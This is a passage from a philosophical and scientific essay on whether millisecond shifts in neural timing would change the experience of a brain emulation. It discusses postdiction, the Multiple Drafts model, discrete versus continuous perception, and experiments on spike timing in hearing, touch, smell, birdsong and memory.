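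Dennett and Kinsbourne propose the Multiple Drafts model. On their account, a circuit has to detect a feature only once, and the result can then affect speech, memory and action without being presented again to an inner audience. Many processes revise the brain's interpretation in parallel, and no version is definitive. What people say they experienced depends partly on when someone asks them.

### When the brain represents an event, and when it represents it as happening

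Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine a British commander in Calcutta in 1815. On day 35 he hears of a battle at New Orleans on day 15, and on day 40 he hears of a peace treaty signed on day 1. Because the letters are dated, he concludes that the treaty came first. They argue that the brain can likewise represent A as happening before B even if it registers B first.

Neural signals don't carry timestamps. The brain might instead match them by their content, as a film editor slides a soundtrack until the sounds fit the pictures. Hogendoorn (2021) similarly proposes that the brain represents a whole timeline at once and predicts ahead to compensate for its own delays.

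Neural timing still matters in two ways. To see whether a spot is moving left or right, the brain must register which position the spot occupied first, so the signals must keep their timing until a circuit has worked out the direction. The result can then travel at almost any speed, provided it arrives in time to guide action. A replacement neuron that fires a millisecond late might therefore cause an error in a motion detector but be harmless further along the pathway.

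### Colour phi and the cutaneous rabbit

In 1976, Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau reported an illusion now known as colour phi. They flashed a red spot and then, 200 milliseconds after it first appeared, a green spot a short distance away. People saw a single moving spot that turned abruptly from red to green about halfway across. But the brain had no information about the change to green or the direction of movement until the second flash.

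The cutaneous rabbit, which Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick described in 1972, is a similar illusion of touch. A machine taps someone's arm, for example five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps. The person feels the taps move up the arm in even steps, as if a small animal were hopping along it. The person already feels the second tap slightly above the wrist, although the first tap near the elbow comes 200 to 800 milliseconds after it. If the machine stops after the five wrist taps, the person feels them all at the wrist.

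Psychologists call such effects postdiction, because a later event changes how an earlier one seems to have been.

### Revised memory or delayed experience

Dennett and Kinsbourne consider two explanations of colour phi. In the Orwellian explanation, named after the officials in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* who rewrite historical records, the person sees a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one, but the brain immediately replaces the memory of this with a memory of movement. In the Stalinesque explanation, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain delays the experience until it has invented the movement, so the person has a false experience and remembers it correctly.

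Asking people to press a button as soon as they see red would not settle which explanation is true. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people would respond about equally fast whether or not a green spot followed, which would make a 200-millisecond delay unlikely. This seems to support the Orwellian explanation, since people press the button before the green spot could have affected them. But a defender of the Stalinesque explanation can say that unconscious processing triggered the press. The two explanations also predict the same reports, and people could not tell from their own experience which was true.

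Both sides can agree about where and when the false information enters the brain's processing. They disagree only about whether this happens before or after the person becomes conscious of the spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that this is "a difference that makes no difference". They compare the dispute to asking when a text was published if its author emailed out many drafts and most readers read an early one.

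This conclusion needs the further premise that being conscious of something consists only in the effects information has in the brain and on what the person judges, remembers and does. Without that premise, there could be a fact about the experience that nobody can discover. Anyone who thinks experience is something more can insist that the person either did or did not see a stationary red spot.

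Researchers might also use a theory of the neural basis of consciousness to decide between the explanations. With Yates's theory, for example, they could check whether synchrony connected the areas representing the stationary red spot to higher areas before the green flash. Dennett and Kinsbourne could reply that such theories are supported largely by people's reports, which fit both explanations. That is a good reason for caution, but a theory that worked well in clearer cases would still provide some evidence about this one.

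Their claim is limited to short intervals. If on Monday someone remembers a woman who was not at Sunday's party, the false memory clearly came after the experience of the party. When the gap between the flashes is somewhat longer, people instead report two stationary spots and a later sense that one must have moved.

### A millisecond that alters no judgement

Suppose the circuit that detects green in an emulation finishes a millisecond late, but a later step makes up for the delay. The copy judges, remembers and acts exactly as the original would. If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, the copy's experience is also the same, because there was no exact moment of becoming conscious of green that the delay could shift. The experience would be different if the delay made the spot seem to turn green nearer the end of its path.

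Godfrey-Smith's claim about the extra millisecond requires two assumptions. One is that a particular stretch of brain activity underlies the experience, while earlier and later activity only leads up to it or follows from it. The other is that the experience lasts as long as that stretch.

Dennett and Kinsbourne reject the first assumption because they think any boundary between conscious and unconscious processing would be arbitrary. Godfrey-Smith could answer that a vague boundary is enough. A cloud has no sharp edge, but it has grown if it is larger wherever one might reasonably draw the edge. An experience with no exact beginning or end might last a millisecond longer in the same sense.

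Dennett and Kinsbourne can challenge the second assumption by pointing out that saying "a bright, brief flash of red light" takes much longer than the flash did, and that saying it more slowly does not describe a longer flash. Godfrey-Smith can reply that he means the duration of the experience itself, not the duration it represents. So to deny that the extra millisecond makes any difference, Dennett and Kinsbourne have to assume that an experience has no duration beyond what shows up in the person's judgements, memories and actions.

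### How finely people perceive time

Tests of perception measure how small a timing difference people can detect. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) gives the following typical figures.

| Task | Approximate limit |
|---|---|
| Telling two clicks from one | 1–3 ms apart |
| Telling two taps on the skin from one | 10 ms apart |
| Telling two flashes from one | 25 ms apart |
| Noticing flicker or flutter in a series of flashes or sounds | 16 ms between them |
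| Noticing that two discs did not appear simultaneously | 40 ms apart |
| Saying which of two events came first | 20–50 ms apart |

The first three are tests of gap detection. The limit for judging which of two events came first is about the same whether the events affect one sense or two, such as sight and hearing.

These limits depend on what people are asked to judge, so the fact that a one-millisecond shift is smaller than almost all of them does not show that it cannot affect experience. In 1973, Robert Efron presented pairs of sounds, flashes or vibrations that differed only in which member came first. People could easily tell the pairs apart even when the interval between the two members was a fraction of what they needed to say which came first. Herzog and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people saw apparent motion when two visual stimuli came only 3 milliseconds apart.

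Mark Elliott and Anne Giersch draw a similar conclusion about simultaneity. According to the editorial *Sub- and Supra-Second Timing*, they suggest that events 50 to 60 milliseconds apart can seem simultaneous even when indirect behavioural measures show that the brain processes them in sequence. A difference in timing that people cannot report may therefore still affect what they do. It may also affect their experience in a way they were not asked about.

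### Does a limit on discrimination limit experience?

The philosopher Delia Graff Fara raised a puzzle about clocks. An hour hand turns a sixth of a degree in twenty seconds and looks still to someone watching. A smoothly sweeping second hand turns through the same angle in 28 milliseconds. If the hour hand looks still because its movement is too small to see, the second hand should look still for those 28 milliseconds, yet it never looks still.

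Fara concluded that we see the hour hand's tiny movements but fail to notice them. If so, discrimination tests measure only what people notice, and a millisecond's difference could be part of experience even if no one could report it.

Phillips, in *Indiscriminability and Experience of Change*, objects that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. It would imply that we see movements of a millionth of a degree, and that a microscope merely helps us notice what we could already see. To solve the puzzle, he proposes that what we experience over a very short time depends on what we experience over a longer one. At every moment the viewer is seeing the second hand move between two positions far enough apart to distinguish, so it never looks still, even though the viewer does not see its separate movement in each millisecond.

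If Phillips is right, experience is not a string of millisecond-long pieces, each with its own content, so a change confined to one millisecond need not change what the experience is like. But the discrimination tests do not establish this by themselves, since Fara can accept their results too.

### Slow percepts from fast processing

Herzog and colleagues explain the very different limits by dividing perception into two stages. Unconscious processing is almost continuous and can register fine differences in timing. It may take up to 400 milliseconds to settle on an interpretation, and all the features of the scene then become conscious at once. They compare this to a digital watch that counts the rapid vibrations of a quartz crystal but changes its display only once a minute. Unlike the display, conscious percepts need not come at regular intervals.

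On this account, unconscious processing gives a 50-millisecond flash a label meaning "50 milliseconds", just as it gives the flash a colour. The person becomes conscious of the duration and the colour together, rather than experiencing the flash for 50 milliseconds.

Herzog and colleagues' main evidence comes from verniers, which are pairs of vertical bars with one slightly to the left or right of the other. When two verniers with opposite offsets appeared one after the other, over a total of 60 milliseconds, people saw a single vernier that combined the two offsets. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex as late as 400 milliseconds after the verniers appeared could still make either offset count for more. Herzog and colleagues infer that people could not have become conscious of the combined vernier before then.

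Later work from the same research programme found a longer period. *Spatiotemporal feature integration within discrete time windows provides evidence for discrete perception* reports that people combined offsets within a stream of apparently moving lines for up to 450 milliseconds, and could not avoid doing so. Ordinary models of decision-making do not easily explain such results, because they would reach a decision about the first offset before the second appeared. *Feature integration within discrete time windows* therefore presents a model that stores the evidence and combines it only when the window ends. In *All in Good Time* (2020), Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig argue that long-lasting postdiction supports the two-stage account.

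Many postdictive effects are much shorter. Michel (2020) says researchers have documented a wide variety of them between 100 and 150 milliseconds. He finds a delay of that length unsurprising, since signals from the eye take 50 or 60 milliseconds just to reach the visual cortex.

The two-stage account is Stalinesque, because it holds that experience occurs only after the brain has finished its interpretation. An Orwellian can accept the vernier result but say that people had an earlier experience, which the magnetic pulse caused them to misremember. In *Postdiction and the speed of consciousness*, Phillips also denies that postdiction shows that awareness is slow or sets any minimum time for it.

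*In the interest of saving time* (Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues, 2018) argues that the evidence is compatible with continuous perception, and that human neural networks could not update experience in discrete steps at the fastest rates researchers have considered. In one continuous account, the sliding window, the brain constantly combines whatever input has arrived over the last fraction of a second.

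Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, reply that a sliding window would first contain one disc, then both, then only the second. People would therefore see a stationary disc, a moving disc and another stationary disc, but they see only the moving disc. This is a good objection to a simple sliding window, but it doesn't rule out continuous perception followed by revision, because people might see the stationary discs and immediately forget them.

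Doerig and colleagues also deny that the brain must change at every moment of an experienced movement, since a single state of a motion detector could represent the whole movement. They say that the experience of motion only seems to extend in time, and they describe their position as close to illusionism, which holds that felt qualities are nothing more than how things seem. Their dispute with Fekete and colleagues is therefore partly philosophical. Peter White, quoted in *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism*, doubts that anyone knows what evidence would demonstrate discrete frames of experience.

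If the two-stage account is correct, a one-millisecond error in an emulation could matter during the unconscious stage, when it might change a duration label or tip the brain towards a different interpretation. If the error only made the finished percept appear after 401 milliseconds instead of 400, the experience would come later but have the same content. Unlike Dennett and Kinsbourne, Herzog and colleagues think an experience occurs at a definite moment, which such a delay would shift.

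### Experience that unfolds through time

On extensional accounts, experience is itself spread out in time. The philosopher Barry Dainton defends one to explain how we hear a melody. Hearing "do" and then "re" in two separate experiences is not the same as hearing "re" follow "do". Dainton argues that one experience lasts long enough to include both notes. The next experience includes "re" and "mi", and the two experiences overlap at "re", so the listener hears it only once.

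According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), Phillips reaches a similar view by a different argument. He argues that we can judge the timing of our experience only by attending to the timing of the events we perceive, and that experience cannot systematically mislead us about its own nature. He infers that the temporal structure of an experience matches the structure the events seem to have. Seeing red does not make an experience red, but Phillips thinks time is different because experience clearly has a temporal structure of its own.

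Colour phi is difficult for this view to explain, because the spot seems to move before the green flash has occurred. Dainton suggests that the brain waits before settling on an interpretation, and that the experience then unfolds in the order it seems to. The philosopher Rick Grush objects that such a delay would cause more problems than Dainton recognises.

Phillips instead takes stretches of several hundred milliseconds to be the basic units of experience. What someone experiences 100 milliseconds after the red flash can then depend on the whole stretch, including the green flash still to come. Builes and Impagnatiello, in *Experience and Time*, object that accounts whose basic experiences extend over time make experience depend implausibly on the future. If the green light were switched off at the last moment, the viewer would have been seeing a stationary spot at 100 milliseconds, not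 a moving one. A defender could reply that whether a runner is on the winning lap also depends on what happens later, but the comparison seems poor because what someone is seeing now seems to be settled by how things are for them now.

If a flash follows a button press after a short delay, people judge the two events to be closer together than they were, and sometimes perceive them in the wrong order. The philosopher Gerardo Viera takes this to show that the timing of experience does not always mirror the timing of what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this threatens only extensional accounts that require strict mirroring even at very short timescales. However, those short timescales are the relevant ones for an error of a millisecond.

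Viera still thinks extensional accounts may be right about timing within a single sense over periods of less than a second. On some models, the brain measures such periods by how its own activity changes, much as ripples on a lake show how long ago a pebble fell in. In those cases, the experience may unfold in step with the neural process.

Extensional accounts would support part of Godfrey-Smith's argument, because if experience has a duration of its own, it makes sense to ask whether it lasted a millisecond longer. But he also needs the experience to last exactly as long as some process in the brain. Dainton takes no position in *Stream of Consciousness* on how experience relates to the physical world, and Phillips matches the timing of experience to the apparent timing of events, not to neural activity. Suppose the process underlying the experience of a note lasts 501 milliseconds in the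 copy instead of 500, but the note seems no longer. On Phillips's principle, there would be no reason to say that the experience was longer. Listeners couldn't confirm an exact match either, since nobody can judge the length of a half-second note to the nearest millisecond.

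## Whether millisecond differences change what is perceived or done

People can detect a difference of a hundredth of a millisecond between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other, though they cannot judge the length of a half-second note to the nearest millisecond. Researchers look for similar effects of neural timing by changing when spikes or stimulation pulses occur, keeping their number as constant as they can, and checking whether the person or animal perceives or does something different.

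### Microseconds between the ears

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. If the head is roughly a sphere of radius r and the sound comes from a distant source at an angle θ from straight ahead, the difference in arrival time is about

(r/c)(θ + sin θ),

where c is the speed of sound and θ is in radians. For a radius of 8.75 centimetres, the difference is about 656 microseconds for a sound directly to one side, 89 microseconds at 10 degrees and 9 microseconds at 1 degree. Under good conditions, people can tell apart two sounds in front of them whose directions differ by about a degree.

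Sounds from one side are also louder in the nearer ear, so researchers use headphones to isolate the effect of timing. Both ears receive the same sound at the same loudness, but one receives it slightly later. This delay should barely change the number of spikes each ear sends. The listener hears a single sound that shifts towards the ear that received it first, and the best listeners notice a delay of about 10 microseconds.

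The circuit responsible begins in the auditory nerve, whose fibres tend to fire at a particular point in each cycle of a low-pitched sound. Relay cells carry this timing to the medial superior olive, a group of brainstem cells that receive signals from both ears and fire most when spikes from the two sides arrive together. In 1948, the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed that axons of different lengths delay the signals by different amounts. If the left ear's signal takes 200 microseconds longer than the right ear's to reach a cell, that cell will respond best when the sound reaches the left ear 200 microseconds before the right, which happens when the source is somewhat to the left. A row of cells with different delays would form a map of directions.

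Barn owls have a similar arrangement. In gerbils and other small mammals, recordings suggest that most cells on each side of the brain respond best to sounds from far over on the opposite side, and that the balance of activity between the two sides indicates the direction. In both cases, a difference of microseconds changes which cells fire and how often. Later brain areas can use this change in firing without microsecond precision of their own.

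The leaky neuron with a time constant of 10 milliseconds would be poor at this job. Two inputs half a millisecond apart would still bring it to 1.95a, where a is the effect of one input, compared with 2a if they arrived together. Cells in the medial superior olive lose charge much faster. In a cell with a time constant of 0.3 milliseconds, the same two inputs would reach only 1.19a. Even in such a cell, a gap of 10 microseconds lowers the peak by less than 2 per cent, so the brain has to combine evidence from many cells and many cycles of the sound.

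Suppose surgeons replaced the left auditory nerve with units that each fired a millisecond late. That delay is longer than sound takes to travel from one ear to the other, so a click from straight ahead would seem to come from far to the right. The apparent position of a steady tone of 1,000 cycles a second might hardly change, because a millisecond is exactly one cycle and the spikes from the two ears would line up again. If the surgeons replaced both nerves with these units, sounds would seem to come from the same directions as before.

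A patient might also adjust. In 2015, Régis Trapeau and Marc Schönwiesner had people wear digital earplugs that delayed sound in one ear by 625 microseconds. The wearers' judgements of direction shifted at first, then partly recovered over the following days.

### Pulses delivered straight to the cortex

The brainstem circuit is specialised for comparing input from the two ears, so it shows little about how sensitive the rest of the brain is to timing. To test the cortex, researchers stimulate it directly. In *Millisecond-scale differences in neural activity in auditory cortex can drive decisions*, Yang, DeWeese and colleagues (2008) placed two electrodes 1.1 millimetres apart in the auditory cortex of 26 rats. They tested whether the rats could distinguish stimulation of both sites at once from stimulation of one site 1 to 100 milliseconds after the other. The rats could use differences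 as short as 3 milliseconds to decide how to respond.

The smallest timing difference that rats can detect varies across the cortex. In *Differences in sensitivity to neural timing among cortical areas*, Yang and Zador (2012) delivered pulses directly to rats' brains. The rats could detect a timing difference of 1 millisecond in the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers, but needed 15 milliseconds in the visual cortex. Because the pulses bypassed the eye, slow processing there could not explain the result. The limits also depended on experience, since rats with clipped whiskers were worse at using fine timing in the barrel cortex and training partly restored the ability.

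Rats can also detect synchrony between distant areas. In *Synchronization Across Sensory Cortical Areas by Electrical Microstimulation* (2013), researchers stimulated the visual and touch areas on both sides of the brain. Rats learned to distinguish two patterns that used the same sites but differed in which sites received pulses together, and they did better when the synchrony was tighter. This shows that synchrony between areas can affect later processing, as Crick and Koch's theory requires. It doesn't show that synchrony joins the features of an object, since the rats may have learned only to recognise two artificial patterns.

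Mice did much worse in a more recent experiment with longer intervals. In *A spatial code for temporal information is necessary for efficient sensory learning*, Bagur, Bourg and colleagues (2025) used light to activate neurons in the auditory cortex of mice bred to have light-sensitive cells. The mice had to lick after one pattern of light and hold back after another. The researchers had first recorded from other mice to find patterns that differed in timing but produced nearly the same average firing rate in each neuron.

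| Patterns the mice had to tell apart | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spot A or spot B | Which neurons fired | 70 per cent correct after about 700 trials |
| 15 or 4 flashes a second, with unequal firing | Rhythm and firing rate | 70 per cent correct after about 70 trials |
| 15 or 4 flashes a second, with matched firing | Rhythm only | No mouse learned it in 2,500 trials |
| A then B, or B then A | Order only | No mouse learned it in 2,500 trials |

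Some mice continued for up to 6,000 trials. Two of seven then reached about 60 per cent on the order task, where guessing gives 50, and none learned to use the rhythm. A computer program could identify every pattern from the recorded activity in steps of 10 milliseconds, so the information was present in the cortex, but the mice apparently could not easily use it to learn when to lick.

Rats can use a gap of 3 milliseconds, yet mice struggle to tell which of two quarter-second bursts came first. Bagur and colleagues explain that when two sites in the cortex become active within a few milliseconds of each other, their signals interact, and the size of the gap affects which other neurons fire. The leaky neuron with a threshold of 1.8a, for example, fires when two inputs arrive together but not when they arrive 3 milliseconds apart. In the mouse experiment, the researchers started B 250 milliseconds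 after A to keep the two from interacting. By then, almost none of A's effect on such a cell remained.

Mice can learn to distinguish a rising sound from the same sound played backwards, so their brains must normally convert slow timing into some other form. Bagur and colleagues played 140 sounds to mice and recorded activity along the auditory pathway. Cells in the midbrain usually responded about as strongly to a sound as to its reversal, but many cells in the auditory cortex responded mainly to one of the two. Artificial neural networks trained to sort sounds into categories developed a code similar to the cortex's, but a network trained only to compress and clean up sounds did not.

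The light in the experiment activated large groups of cells together and did not control their firing more finely than a few tens of milliseconds. The experiment therefore shows that mice have trouble learning from slow patterns in the cortex, but not what would happen if someone shifted individual spikes by a millisecond.

### Felt vibration

A rat's choice shows that its brain can use a timing difference, but not what the rat feels, if anything. People can describe what they feel. In 2017, Ingvars Birznieks and Richard Vickery applied brief taps to people's skin, each of which made the responding nerve fibres fire a single spike. They grouped the taps into bursts and asked how fast the vibration felt. The answers depended mainly on the length of the silent gap between bursts, rather than the number of spikes or bursts per second.

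Suppose one train has a tap every 25 milliseconds, and another has pairs of taps 5 milliseconds apart, with 45 milliseconds of silence between pairs. Both contain 40 taps a second. If the gap alone determines the felt frequency, the first should feel like 1/0.025, or 40 cycles a second, and the second like 1/0.045, or about 22.

Skin is elastic, so perhaps the taps in a burst affected it differently from evenly spaced ones. *Temporal patterns in electrical nerve stimulation* reports an experiment that avoided this problem by stimulating the nerve electrically. Recordings confirmed that the pulses activated the nerve reliably even when they were only 4.35 milliseconds apart. The gap between bursts again predicted the frequency people felt, so the same number of spikes produced different sensations when their timing changed.

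The effect does not depend on a special type of receptor either. On the standard view, one type produces the fluttering sensation of slow vibration and another the hum of vibration above about 60 cycles a second. But Birznieks, McIntyre and colleagues found in *Tactile sensory channels over-ruled by frequency decoding system* (2019) that the pattern of spikes determined the felt frequency whichever type of receptor carried them. It is still unclear how the brain reads the pattern; according to the review *Tapping Into the Language of Touch*, fifty years of research had not identified an easily interpretable code for vibration frequency in the cortex.

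These experiments provide the most direct evidence that the timing of spikes can change what people feel, but they do not show that a difference of one millisecond is enough. Shortening the silent gap from 45 to 44 milliseconds raises the predicted frequency from 22.2 to 22.7 cycles a second, a difference of about 2 per cent, normally too small for people to notice. If every spike arrived a millisecond late, the gaps and the predicted frequency would stay the same.

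### Artificial smells

Relative timing also matters in smell. Cells in the nose with the same type of receptor send signals to the same glomerulus, a small cluster of connections in the olfactory bulb. A real odour activates many glomeruli in sequence. In *Manipulating synthetic optogenetic odors reveals the coding logic of olfactory perception*, Chong, Moroni and colleagues (2020) used light to create artificial odours in mice. They trained the mice to recognise a sequence of six glomeruli, then replaced some of the glomeruli or shifted their timing and measured how often the mice still recognised the odour.

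Recognition depended on when the glomeruli became active relative to one another, and the earlier ones mattered more. When the researchers changed which glomerulus came first, recognition of the odour fell by 30 per cent, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Symphony of scents* (2020). This figure alone does not measure the effect of timing, because putting a new glomerulus first is different from reordering the old ones. The model that Chong and colleagues fitted to all the experiments is better evidence because it separates these two changes.

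The timing of the sequence within the mouse's sniff made little difference to recognition. Yet Matthew Smear and colleagues had shown in 2011 that mice could learn to detect a shift of only 10 milliseconds relative to the sniff. So an animal can learn to use a timing difference that plays little part in how it recognises an odour. Similarly, months of reward may have taught the rats with electrodes in their cortex to use signals they would otherwise ignore.

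### Spikes that move muscles

In the control of movement, the muscle itself responds to spike timing, so no later neuron has to decode it. The force of a contraction can depend strongly on the spacing of the spikes that drive it. Two spikes close together may produce much more force than two further apart.

Birdsong provides some of the best evidence. Claire Tang, Samuel Sober and colleagues recorded from a brain area that controls singing in Bengalese finches. Robinson (2014), in *For Motor Outputs, as for Sensory Inputs, Spike Timing Carries More Information*, explains that the pattern of spikes revealed much more about the song than their number did. The study itself, *Millisecond-Scale Motor Encoding in a Cortical Vocal Area*, suggests that such small differences could affect the sound through the birds' vocal muscles. In starlings, these muscles produce full force within about 1.7 milliseconds,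 according to *Superfast Vocal Muscles Control Song Production in Songbirds*. *Millisecond-scale motor coding precedes sensorimotor learning in songbirds* reports that the precise timing is already present in young birds before they learn to sing, so it is not just a product of practice.

Hawk moths show similar precision in flight. *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* estimates that, in all ten muscles studied, one has to measure spikes to a precision of between 0.8 and 2.0 milliseconds to keep the information they carry about the moth's movements.

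Such recordings don't show whether the timing causes the movement or merely varies with it. In 2017, Kyle Srivastava, Sober and colleagues tested this in the breathing muscles of Bengalese finches. They delivered three electrical pulses and moved only the middle one by a few milliseconds. This changed the air pressure the bird produced, even though the number of pulses and the total time stayed the same.

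If a copy of a finch's brain controlled a real finch's muscles, a millisecond of random error in the timing of its motor neurons might noticeably change the song. Human arm and leg muscles respond much more slowly, so they would smooth out more of the error.

### When only the number of spikes counts

In some tasks, timing hardly matters. Histed and Maunsell (2013), in *Cortical neural populations can guide behavior by integrating inputs linearly*, trained mice to report when light had activated neurons in their visual cortex, and varied how the light was spread over time. Within about 100 milliseconds, the mice's performance depended on the total amount of light, not on whether it came in a brief burst or more gradually. Making the neurons fire more synchronously gave no advantage.

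Synchronous spikes do not necessarily have a larger effect. The ten inputs to the leaky neuron in the earlier example raised its voltage much higher when they arrived together, but only because the cell received few inputs and their effects faded quickly. If a large population adds up activity over 100 milliseconds, shifting a spike by one millisecond changes the total only if it moves the spike into or out of that period.

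The result does not extend to every kind of detection. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* reports that earlier studies showed animals can detect strong stimulation of even a single neuron, and that detection depends on the type of neuron and the timing of its spikes.

Another experiment tested the regularity of spikes separately from their rate. Purkinje cells carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, and some of them control eye movements. In several mouse models of movement disorders, these cells fire more irregularly than normal, which led some researchers to think that irregularity itself might disturb movement. Payne, French and colleagues (2019), in *Cerebellar Purkinje cells control eye movements with a rapid rate code*, stimulated the cells in mice with half-second trains of light pulses. At each average rate, every train had the same number of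 pulses, evenly spaced in some trains and irregularly spaced in others, and the irregularity had no effect of its own on movement.

The timing of the spikes still matters. The eye movements followed changes in the cells' firing with a precision of 3 to 5 milliseconds. Each pulse moved the eye slightly, soon after it arrived, whatever the spacing of the pulses before it. If all the spikes came 10 milliseconds late, the eye would move late too.

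Regular firing may still matter in a way this experiment did not test. *Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum*, published in 2026, describes simulations in which regular firing made neighbouring Purkinje cells more synchronous, because the electrical fields around the cells influenced one another. Payne and colleagues used light to impose the same timing, regular or irregular, on many cells at once, so their experiment could not show how irregular firing affects coordination between cells that set their own timing.

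### What makes a difference matter

Differences in how the receiving cells use spikes explain much of the disagreement. Coincidence detectors in the medial superior olive convert microsecond differences in spike timing into different firing rates, and fast muscles convert millisecond differences into different forces. A circuit that adds up activity over a tenth of a second discards timing differences of both sizes.

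The same neurons can supply both circuits that depend on millisecond timing and circuits that don't. *Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex* describes cells in the touch area of the monkey cortex that carry information about both the strength and the frequency of a vibration. Changes in strength affect how much the cells fire over tens to hundreds of milliseconds, while frequency is reflected in the timing of their spikes to about a millisecond. Jitter of a few milliseconds might therefore blur the information about frequency but leave the information about strength intact.

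Whether timing matters also depends on the task. Histed and Maunsell's mice only had to notice that something had happened, so the total neural activity was enough. Identifying the kind of vibration or the direction of a sound requires information that the total does not contain. Someone who tested an emulation only on whether it detected lights and sounds could easily conclude that its timing was good enough, even if it was too imprecise for these other tasks.

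The effect of a delay also depends on which timing relationship it changes. Delaying the signal from one ear changes the perceived direction of a sound, but delaying both by the same amount does not. A single timing tolerance for the whole brain is therefore hard to justify, even for an emulation judged only on behaviour.

### Pushing human rhythms into and out of step

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in healthy people's brains, so they try to shift brain rhythms from outside. One method is transcranial alternating current stimulation, in which electrodes on the scalp deliver a weak current that rises and falls at a chosen frequency. With two sites, researchers can make the currents rise together (in phase) or have one rise as the other falls (in anti-phase). Most memory studies use the theta range, roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second. At 6 cycles a second, switching from in-phase to anti-phase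 shifts one current by 83 milliseconds, so these experiments test timing differences much larger than a millisecond.

In an influential 2019 study, Robert Reinhart and John Nguyen tested people aged 60 to 76. According to the review *Theta-gamma-coupling as predictor of working memory performance*, 25 minutes of in-phase stimulation over the front and side of the brain improved their working memory for at least 50 minutes. Godfrey-Smith cites such results as evidence that rhythms affect how the brain functions. He considers them more convincing than the studies of attention in flies, because the researchers changed the rhythms directly.

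Later results have been much less consistent. In *Dual-site theta stimulation modulates connectivity, but not sequence memory in older adults* (2026), Ehrhardt, Lodema and colleagues gave 43 people aged 60 to 80 in-phase, anti-phase and sham stimulation in separate sessions. The participants saw series of pictures and later judged whether two of the pictures were in the right order. Accuracy was 0.4 percentage points lower with in-phase stimulation than with sham, and 0.9 points higher with anti-phase than with sham, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

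The anti-phase condition seemed to help the oldest participants more, the opposite of what one would expect if memory only needed the two areas to be in step. Recordings after the sessions showed stronger theta coupling between the stimulated areas in both active conditions. The study was not a direct replication of Reinhart and Nguyen's because it tested a different kind of memory.

Other studies make the pattern harder to interpret. *Differential online and offline effects of theta-tACS on memory encoding and retrieval* notes that most studies reporting better memory for facts and events used anti-phase stimulation. Ociepka, Chinta and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation*, stimulated one site at a time in 62 young adults and found no improvement in working memory. This result raises doubts about how reliably such weak currents affect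 memory, although the study did not test synchrony between sites.

A second method imposes rhythms through the senses. In 2017, Andrew Clouter and colleagues showed people short films paired with sounds, with the brightness and volume rising and falling four times a second. People were better at remembering which sound went with which film when the brightness and volume had risen and fallen together. *Effects of phase synchronization and frequency specificity* describes this as the first experimental evidence that theta synchrony causes better memory for such associations in people. The same research group later repeated the finding.

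Serin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate it independently in a preregistered study, *Does theta synchronicity of sensory information enhance associative memory?* Their 32 participants heard each sound again and chose its film from four, so guessing would have been right about 25 per cent of the time.

| How the film and sound varied | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Together, 4 times a second | 41.4% |
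| Out of step, 4 times a second | 42.0% |
| Together, 1.7 times a second | 45.1% |
| No flicker | 48.8% |

Serin and colleagues found that synchrony made no detectable difference to memory, and that the steady films were easier to remember than the flickering ones. In the original study, the steady films lasted half as long as the flickering ones, which may explain why people remembered them less well. The difference in length cannot explain why Serin and colleagues found no effect of synchrony, since the synchronous and asynchronous films were the same length. However, they showed these two kinds in separate blocks instead of mixing them, which might matter if people pay more attention to synchronous films when they see both kinds close together.

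Simeonov and Das (2025), in *The rhythm of memory*, also found that people remembered steady pictures and sounds better than flickering ones. Their 42 participants took part online at home, where the researchers had little control over exact timing. The experiment also had no out-of-step condition, so it is weak evidence about synchrony. Together, the two studies suggest that flicker is distracting, which makes its other effects on memory hard to measure.

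These failures weaken one of Godfrey-Smith's reasons for thinking that rhythms have a function, although he cited electrical stimulation, not flicker. They provide little evidence about his theory of experience, because the participants answered questions about what they remembered. A person's experience of a film might change without affecting how well they remember which sound accompanied it.

### What reports cannot reveal

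Each of these experiments ends with an act, such as a lick, an eye movement or an answer to a question. Changing the timing of an earlier event can affect the act only if it changes the processing that follows the event and produces the act. If that processing stays the same, the subject will do and say the same things, even if the experience was different.

Suppose a unit in an emulation finishes a millisecond late, but the next unit has to wait for a slower signal anyway, so the delay has no further effects. Experiments that rely on what subjects report or do cannot test whether such a delay is felt, even with more subjects or better clocks. An electrode could detect the late spike, but showing that it altered the experience would take a theory that rests largely on reports.

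A timing difference that people don't notice may still have an effect. Serin and colleagues found no clear evidence that people could tell synchronous films from asynchronous ones, but the difference would still have affected memory if Clouter's result had held up. *Neocortical and Hippocampal Theta Oscillations Track Audiovisual Integration* (2025) reports that when people recalled films of speech whose sound and picture had been out of step, their auditory cortex reproduced the rhythm of the speech less accurately than it did for in-step films, although their memory scores were no worse. A different question might have revealed an effect that the memory test missed, so one negative result shows only that a timing difference did not affect one task.

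Positive results are also limited, because a change in timing that alters what people say they feel must also have altered the processing that produced their words. The burst-gap experiments are good evidence that spike timing affects felt vibration, but they don't show whether Chalmers or Godfrey-Smith is right, because both allow experience to change when function does.

The disagreement over idle differences therefore has to rest on other arguments, such as Chalmers's case of the switched circuits. That case counts against large unnoticed changes in experience, but not against the tiny change Godfrey-Smith expects from an extra millisecond.

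## Whether noise makes an approximate copy good enough

Chance events in the brain, such as a synapse failing to release its transmitter, make the same neuron behave differently from one occasion to the next. If this noise already makes a neuron's timing vary by several milliseconds, a replacement that fires a millisecond late seems less worrying. Chalmers argues that a copy therefore only has to do what the original brain might have done if the noise had been a little different.

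### Rounding errors and chaos

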